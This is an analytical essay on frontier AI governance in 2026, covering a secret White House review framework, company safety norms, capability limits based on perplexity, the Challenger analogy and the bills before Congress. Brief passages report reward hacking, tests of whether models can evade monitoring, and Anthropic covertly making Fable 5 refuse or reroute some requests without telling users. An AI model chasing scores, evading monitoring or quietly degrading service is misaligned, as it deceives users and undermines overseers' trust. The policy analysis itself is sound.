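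The secret federal framework for reviewing models looks like a good example. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source companies were generally not part of the government's discussions. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), from 28 groups, warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture", in which an industry's leading firms shape rules for their own benefit. A lawsuit in September produced 132 pages of government records, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found very little in them. The framework was still secret in October, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

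Accounts differ on how much of a head start the large companies had. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. But on the day of the August briefing, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three and Meta had yet to see the details. Both reports could be true if officials had shown the companies only an early version.

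The framework's secrecy fits the charge better than its contents do. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models from top American developers. A company can publish a model's weights at any time, while OpenAI or Anthropic may have to wait 30 days to release a closed model. On this point, the framework burdens the established firms and spares some of their cheapest competitors.

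Open models are exempt from the framework "at least for now", according to CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026). That could change, and an open developer that hasn't read the framework can't prepare in case it does. Smaller developers of closed models may already be worse off. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports fears that companies outside the briefings won't volunteer for review because they know too little about it. If customers came to treat the review as a mark of quality, those companies would lose business.

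The White House accord of 29 September is better evidence for the critics. Six companies agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties or supervising federal agency. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, every signatory already had such measures, and the text suggests that turning them into law may make sense. If Congress did so, the signatories would already comply and smaller companies would have to start from nothing. A compliance programme costing $10 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion, but 20% for one with $50 million.

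Legislators can prevent most of this by exempting small companies, as California did with its $500 million threshold. Supporters of that law can fairly say that it burdens leading developers but not newcomers.

Other critics accuse the same companies of wanting rules that are too weak. In October Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, attacked a leaked draft of a federal bill that he believed Anthropic was promoting. According to 凤凰网, he objected that it would override stricter state laws and make it very hard for the government to stop a dangerous model. The two complaints are compatible, because an established company benefits most from rules that it already meets and its rivals don't. Such rules may be weaker than California's but still stricter than having none.

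The developers reply that no company can slow down alone. In the summer, 1,293 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, signed a statement saying so, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'*. They asked the US government to help develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Such limits would bind the leading companies first, since they are closest to automating their research, but could also preserve the current ranking. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the public positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found many proposals but few clear rules.

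If the leading developers agreed to delay their models for safety, a court could treat that as an illegal agreement to restrict output. Amodei has suggested an exemption from antitrust law for safety work, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thinks it unnecessary. Antitrust lawyers are right to be suspicious, because a joint delay for safety would look much the same from outside as a joint delay to raise prices, and officials would need test results to tell them apart.

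Anthropic has also burdened rivals directly. When it launched Fable 5, it secretly made the model less useful for building frontier AI systems. It said that other developers might build dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile". In response to customers' anger, Anthropic soon promised to tell users whenever the model refused such a request or passed it to a weaker one, but it kept the restriction.

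### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

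The clause makes some sense, because refusing a dangerous request prevents less harm, and mostly sends customers elsewhere, if anyone can already get the same help from a rival's model. The prospect of a quick response can also discourage a rival from dropping its safeguards. In the earlier delay game, a developer that releases alone gets 4 until the other responds, and then both get 1. If the response comes after a quarter of the model's commercial life, the early release is worth 1.75 on average, less than the 3 from mutual delay. Releasing early beats mutual delay only if the rival takes more than two thirds of the model's commercial life to respond.

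The least careful developer can lower the standard for everyone. Suppose two companies have safeguards with a strength of 80 and a third releases a similar model with safeguards of 20. Under a clause like OpenAI's, both careful companies could go down to 21 and still be more protective than the third. Each would have to judge that the added risk was small, but it could conclude this about its own change even if the two changes together did real damage. The threat of such a response would also do little to deter a company that publishes its weights to undercut everyone else.

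Such releases are likely to keep happening. Commey cites an AI Security Institute estimate that the best open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models from four to seven months earlier. But OpenAI still vets the users of its strongest hacking tools, so it evidently has other reasons to do so. The requirement to announce any change is probably the most valuable part of the clause, because critics can hold the company to it.

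### The race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that a company can start a "race to the top" by adopting a good practice and doing well, which pressures competitors to do the same. Suppose a safety practice lowers a developer's payoff by 2, and staff and customers worth 3 move from a developer that lacks the practice to one that has it. The first number in each cell is the first developer's payoff.

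| | Second adopts | Second doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **First adopts** | −2, −2 | 1, −3 |
| **First doesn't** | −3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each developer does better by adopting the practice, whatever the other does. Both then pay 2 and neither gains an advantage over the other, so this is another prisoner's dilemma, but this one benefits the public. If the practice cost 4 instead of 2, neither developer would adopt it. A race to the top can therefore spread a practice only if it costs no more than the business a company would lose by going without it.

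The record fits this fairly well. OpenAI and Google followed Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks, and OpenAI also followed Anthropic in admitting outside assessors. These practices are a small burden compared with delaying a model. No other large developer copied Anthropic's unconditional promise to pause, which could have been ruinous, and Anthropic eventually dropped it. Imitators can also adopt a weaker version of a practice, as OpenAI did when it gave its assessors narrower access than Anthropic had.

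Both developers in this game would be better off if they agreed not to compete on safety. That gives developers a reason to prefer a modest common standard, such as the September accord, over trying to outdo one another. AI Central points out that the accord required less than any signatory had publicly demanded.

Calvin doubts that Anthropic is leading a race to the top. His nine complaints include $500 billion of orders for computing power, a secret team designing chips, and Claude's growing role in the company's research. He thinks Anthropic's employees would have been outraged if OpenAI had done the same. Amodei's answer, the list of nine costly decisions, shows that Anthropic has given up income for safety, but not that competitors behaved better as a result, which the claim of a race to the top depends on.

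### Practices that last and practices that need a penalty

| Practice | Does it pay without a penalty? |
|---|---|
| Keeping a model's weights private | Yes, for developers that sell access; often not for those that gain from wide adoption |
| Selling a safeguarded version and vetting users of the full one | Yes, while enough vetted users will pay |
| A few weeks of early access for defenders | Usually, if the developer has a lead or lacks capacity |
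| Several months of early access | Seldom, because most of the benefit goes to other people |
| Delaying after a rival has released a similar model | No |
| Keeping strict safeguards after a rival drops its own | Only if customers value them |
| Pausing training | No |

The practices in the first three rows would probably survive even if nobody thought of them as norms, so they are weak evidence that norms restrain developers. To survive, the longer delays and the pause need a penalty for breaking them that is at least as large as the income a developer gives up by complying.

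Existing fines are small when measured in days of revenue. California's maximum for one violation is less than a day's revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, and the European Union's maximum of 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue. By comparison, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for 63 days.

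## Whether the rules must be specified in advance

A long delay or a pause lasts only if breaking it carries a penalty, and nobody can apply a penalty fairly without a rule. Legislators could write that rule before the cases arise, or wait until developers have tried several practices and then write down the one that works.

The argument for writing rules in advance has four premises:

1. Those who act first choose practices that suit them.
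2. Early choices are hard to reverse.
3. People mistake the absence of disaster for proof of safety.
4. Some harms allow no second try.

If all four are true, developers who learn by trial and error will settle into convenient habits and may cause a disaster before anyone corrects them.

The argument for letting practice come first has three:

1. Nobody knows enough beforehand to write good rules.
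2. Rules written early fix the wrong measure.
3. People ignore rules that no practice has prepared them for.

If these are true, early rules will miss the danger or have no effect.

### Whether those who act first suit themselves

Anthropic's latest delay shows why people believe the first premise. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training such a model before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei asked Congress to impose a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, on all frontier developers. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic chose the original date, decides when the work is finished,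 and is the only source for both. The company also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. Tech Trenches accepts that something changed, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

The best objection is that a first act depends on others accepting it, and they can refuse. Amodei describes an example from hiring. He asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but suspects that some candidates cite the practice to fit in. He also thinks the best existing practice is still far from adequate. Recruits can only choose among practices that companies already have, and most of the people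 a catastrophe would hurt have no such choice.

Writing the rules early doesn't remove the developers' influence, though. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the expertise needed to judge frontier systems comes from building them, so it is concentrated in the companies. A legislator writing rules quickly has to rely on the companies for it. The claim about expertise is largely true, but it is as much a reason to pay for independent experts as to write rules early.

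### Whether early choices are hard to reverse

The internet is the usual example of an early choice that lasted. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the internet's designers wrote the first protocols for a small community whose members trusted each other. Researchers were warning about computer security by 1976. In 1988 a graduate student released a program to count the machines on the network and lost control of it, and the program compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. The weaknesses remained, and by 2002 so many groups depended on the network that it was too late to rebuild its foundations.

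But AI developers have reversed several early choices without much trouble. OpenAI published GPT-2 in full after nine months, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Written rules can be harder to undo, and an early one can lock in roughly what an industry wants. Bommasani and colleagues also describe the first American regulation of tobacco, which in 1966 required a one-line warning on cigarette packets that smoking may be hazardous. The companies had lobbied for that line instead of something stronger, and weak federal rules then overrode tougher efforts by the states.

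A choice becomes hard to reverse when other people build on it. The premise is therefore strong for published weights and for AI systems inside power grids or banks, but weak for the headings in a system card.

### The Challenger launch and the normalisation of deviance

On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would fail. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven astronauts died.

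The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch Challenger and concluded that the managers had not knowingly gambled with lives. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights and recorded the damage openly. Each time, the shuttle had come back, so the damage came to look acceptable and the next approval was easier. Engineers once had to show that a flight was safe, but as the launch schedule repeatedly slipped, those who wanted to stop a flight had to show that it was unsafe. Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for this process, in which a group departs from its own safety standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard.

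The shuttle's 24 flights without a disaster were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If the chance of disaster had been 4% on every flight, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen about 38% of the time. Even if the chance had been 11%, they would happen 6% of the time.

Barkett and colleagues compare *Challenger* with two other disasters and argue that AI developers show all four of the mechanisms behind them.

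| Mechanism | In the earlier disasters | Among AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | NASA's slipping launch schedule | Competition between labs, and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from past success | Flights that survived O-ring damage | Models that pass their tests and cause no visible harm, which makes stricter tests harder to argue for |
| Secrecy caused by the organisation's structure | Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant handled small faults informally, so nobody with authority saw the pattern | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release |
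| Weaker independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the certification of the 737 MAX for the regulator | Developers write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks |

An obvious weakness of the comparison is that all three cases ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. An organisation that drifted and then corrected itself would have left no public inquiry to study. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same mechanisms in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which makes the pattern harder to dismiss as bad luck in three cases.

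A more damaging objection is that NASA already had plenty of written rules, and the managers who approved the launch followed the proper procedure. Barkett and colleagues themselves think extra rules are unlikely to be enough, because people normalise a danger while following the rules. *Challenger* is therefore good evidence for the third premise but rather poor evidence that advance rules are the solution.

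Some rules resist drift better than others. A rule that let the engineers' objection stop the launch, whatever the schedule, would have kept *Challenger* on the ground. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff whom product managers can't overrule, written answers to every formal objection, and outside investigators who publish what they find. They also want fresh safety evidence for each new generation of models. That last demand makes particular sense for AI because each frontier model can do things its predecessor couldn't, while each shuttle flight roughly repeated the one before. A clean record is therefore even weaker evidence of safety for a new model than it was for the next shuttle flight.

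### When there is no second try

OpenAI relied on the fourth premise in 2023, when it wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that people "can't just be reactive" about a technology that might threaten human existence. Bommasani and colleagues make the same point using the example of nuclear weapons, whose harm people could predict without observing an explosion.

A track record can't settle whether a precaution is worth taking if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose a precaution would prevent any accident. If an accident would be 20 times as bad as the burden of taking the precaution for one release, the precaution is worth taking when the chance of an accident per release is above 5%, and a few dozen releases would give some idea of whether it is. If an accident would be 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%. It would take about 3,000 releases without an accident to be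 95% confident that the risk was below that, and no industry will have such a record in time to use it.

But this reasoning justifies a precaution against almost anything a person can imagine. Experts disagree about whether large-scale harm from AI is decades or months away, and a rule against the wrong danger has drawbacks. Bommasani and colleagues suggest asking whether a model adds to the risks people already face, such as those from search engines. That narrows the list, although someone still has to estimate the added risk. The premise also applies to fewer releases than its supporters sometimes imply. A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, which allows a second try after many mistakes.

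### How much anyone can know beforehand

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the best recent evidence for the other side in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). OpenAI had been putting open mathematical problems to its models for more than a year when a stronger one suddenly began to solve them. Nobody could have predicted when this would happen. Pachocki expects more such jumps soon but doesn't know what new capabilities they will bring, and he writes that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

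Developers can usefully anticipate a general kind of danger without knowing the details. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, listed hacking as a possible reason for tiered access well before Mythos Preview. But naming a danger is easier than choosing a test for it or deciding what score is too high, and Anthropic struggled with both in biology. The cryptography findings of December also suggest that any list of dangers will always be incomplete. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that AI will gain abilities in ways people weren't considering, some of which will look obvious afterwards.

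### When the law measures the wrong thing

In early 2025 several governments were about to write or revise laws on frontier AI. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that these laws were based on the assumption that models improve mainly through larger pretraining, when companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

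The warning has held up well. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations of training computation, SB 53's threshold for a frontier model, and often far less. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), these include models that advanced the frontier. If McCandlish's figure covers every stage of training that the law counts, some of the most capable models in the world fell outside California's definition in the first year it applied. Anthropic published system cards for its recent models anyway, so its disclosures covered models that the law may not have.

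Supporters of advance rules can answer that legislators may update a threshold. Bommasani and colleagues recommend being ready to change what the threshold measures as well as its value. California's first yearly review is due in 2027, which is quick for a legislature but too late for models released in 2026.

### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

Pachocki proposes a different measure, in which developers agree on common limits to how capable their models become and stay below each limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to go on. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made this company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would govern how far AI may exceed human abilities, and society could raise them as safety techniques improve. Before crossing a limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. For the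 first limit, OpenAI would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The company had already suggested in 2023 capping how much AI capability may grow each year.

OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, together with other tests. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and perplexity measures how unsure it is on average. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, usually called the loss, which is lower for better models. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that solved the mathematical problems about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further surprises between 0.70 and 0.68.

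Perplexity remains useful as models improve. Models eventually get nearly every question right on an ordinary benchmark, but researchers have been able to use perplexity since before GPT-2. It also reflects efficiency improvements that a count of computing operations would miss.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own figures, but objected that loss describes only pretraining. Much of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the scores he used for OpenAI's models. These scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

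| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also expects developers to game any measure that becomes a target. A limit on pretraining would push them towards reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another problem from Kaplan's reply, that labs held at the limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

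Kaplan's numbers are a decisive objection to a limit based on loss alone, but OpenAI didn't propose one. Pachocki had already listed the same weakness and asked for other measurements too. The numbers show how much those other measurements would have to capture. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A rule based only on perplexity would have registered almost no progress in a period when AI models learned to reason.

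Kaplan suggests combining benchmarks taken after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI speeds up research. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies and a wait before a developer uses a new model to build its successor. Anthropic, his own company, already does both. He may be right about them, but he is recommending that competitors adopt his company's practices, just as Pachocki recommends the number that OpenAI has tracked for years. Each proposal is some evidence for the premise that those who act first choose norms that suit them.

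OpenAI has not given a figure for the first limit or named anyone to enforce it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss figures come from tests on its own internal code, which outsiders can't check. Developers also test on different data, so their figures can't be compared directly.

Limiting computing power instead would raise the problem of defining which work the limit should cover. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way and that a company couldn't escape by renaming its projects. Counting everything a company does would meet both requirements, but it would also restrict safety research. They settle for a narrower definition that errs towards counting too much.

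### The White House commitments of 2023

The last premise of the case for emergent practice is that people ignore rules set before any practice exists. We can test this against the commitments that AI companies made to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies made eight promises, on matters such as testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and reporting capabilities. No one was assigned to monitor the promises, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

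Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched for evidence that the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024. Two people separately scored each company on each item. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. The results for single items varied more.

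| Item | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report unsuitable uses | 15 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for all the dangers listed in the promise | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero. A company could score zero and still protect its weights, since it has good reason to keep its security measures private and hadn't promised to publish them. The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with eight companies scoring zero. Those scores are harder to excuse, because such rewards work only if people know about them.

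All sixteen companies reported capabilities, which helps them sell products. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group did better because the promises were closer to how it already did business. Both results fit the view that a written promise mostly records existing practice. But nobody measured what the companies were doing before they signed, so the study can't show how much the promises changed their behavior.

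The study by Wang and colleagues is also a better test of vague promises than of advance rules in general. They had to invent criteria because the original commitments had none. A company that committed "generally" to protecting children could cite almost anything as compliance. Companies have responded better to more precise instructions. The Seoul summit asked them to publish a framework by a fixed date, and twelve had done so by the end of 2025. They also had Anthropic's example to copy, so some practice already existed before the rule. The evidence supports a narrower premise, that companies neglect vague rules that nobody checks.

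### Two early proposals for release norms

Researchers had tried to organise release norms before the White House did. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, published six recommendations on responsible publication. It recognised that a competitor might launch a similar system while a careful developer waited, and that a company might use social responsibility as an excuse for protecting its intellectual property. It also recognised that coordinated disclosure would not carry over easily from software, because no vendor can patch people's inability to spot a convincing fake video.

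The recommendations were not binding and have no clear link to the practices that frontier developers later adopted. The Partnership still describes the accompanying resources as works in progress. In 2023 it published separate guidance on deploying large models.

In May 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford proposed a review board in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*. A developer would announce which models researchers could study, and researchers would apply with a plan for managing the risks. At least three reviewers, one of them from the developer, would judge each application, and the board would then make a recommendation. The developer would make the final decision, but everyone would see if it went against the board. Liang and colleagues expected norms to emerge from a series of decisions about particular models and researchers,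 so they did not try to write the norms themselves.

The board does not seem to have been created. Two weeks after the proposal, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published joint best practices. The plan also covered only research access, but after OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, the most important release decisions were about products. Liang and Bommasani later helped create the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers whether or not they cooperate.

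Neither failure proves that norms must come before institutions. Under both plans, developers would have shared control of their models and received little in return, and those that declined lost nothing.

### The bills before Congress

Congress could add the missing penalty. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, its members had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model.

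Three proposals in Congress differ in how much they specify in advance. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

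Much of what is proposed settles who will decide what counts as safe without defining it. That is sensible given how badly the 10^26 threshold has aged. None of the proposals would repeat Congress's mistake with tobacco by overriding stronger state laws. Companies could also read a statute, whereas most of them cannot read the secret federal framework for reviewing models.

Liability is attractive because the victim brings the case after the harm, so nobody needs to foresee it. But because the case comes afterwards, liability doesn't help with a harm that leaves no chance to try again, or one too large for the developer to pay for.

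Timing is the weak point of the SAFE AI draft, because its rules could be written before the practices they govern and still take effect after the danger arises. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

The case for acting is that restraint has so far been up to each company. *After Mythos*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview responsible, but points out that little would compel the next developer to do the same.

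### Fixing duties and triggers first

A compromise is to fix duties and their triggers in advance and let developers and testers work out through practice which tests and safeguards to use. One such duty might be to hold back a model until outsiders have examined it. SB 53 and the EU's code of practice partly follow this approach.

ARI recommends the safety case, which suits this approach and is already used in aviation and the energy industry. In a safety case, the developer claims that a system is safe enough for a particular use, gives its evidence, and states its assumptions and remaining doubts. The law can require a safety case without specifying any tests. Requiring one also puts the burden of proof back on whoever wants to launch the system.

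A developer free to choose its methods may choose easy ones. Boeing did much of the certification of its own aircraft, and two crashed. Someone other than the developer therefore has to judge whether its case is good enough, and this is where the Stanford plan was weakest. Outsiders also have to be able to check the trigger. They couldn't do so with Anthropic's promise of a risk discussion, because its trigger was a "public deployment" and the policy never defined that term.

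Perplexity makes more sense as a trigger for review than as a limit. A limit set too low stops useful work, whereas a false alarm adds a few weeks of testing. Suppose a review starts whenever a developer's new model has a loss at least 0.02 below its previous best, or a capability score at least 5 points above it. GPT-4.5 would have met the first condition, and o1 and o3 the second. Either condition alone would have missed at least one of these models.

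### A capability that no framework lists

Suppose a new model can name the author of almost any anonymous text from a few paragraphs. It would expose whistleblowers and dissidents, and nobody could make them anonymous again. People have already thought of this danger, as they have of any example one could give, but it fits none of the four categories in OpenAI's governance framework, so it can stand in for a capability nobody has foreseen.

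Under a rule that lists dangerous capabilities, testers would check for hacking and weapons, find nothing new, and approve the model on schedule. If developers relied on practice alone, the outcome would depend on whether someone at the company noticed an unlisted ability and cared. Anthropic noticed what Mythos Preview could do and acted without a rule, but another company might treat such an ability as a selling point.

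The compromise fails in the same way as the list if its triggers name particular dangers. With a general trigger, the jump in capability starts a review, and outside testers spend a fixed period looking for anything the previous model couldn't do. They might still miss a new ability, but if each of five teams independently has a 20% chance of noticing it, at least one will notice it 67% of the time. Several clean reviews in a row would tempt everyone to shorten the next one, as NASA's safe flights did, so the law should set the length of the review.

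The trigger should apply when training ends, because a developer can use a model internally long before releasing it. In the July break-in, the models caused damage during a test.

In the remaining third of cases, users would discover the ability after release. A continuing duty to report such discoveries and respond to them would limit the harm from a hosted model, because the developer could block the requests within hours. Some people would already have lost their anonymity by then. If the weights had been published, the developer could do nothing. For models with published weights, the law would therefore also have to specify one method, requiring developers to offer each model only through their own servers for some months before publishing its weights. This would help only if users found the ability during those months and reported it.
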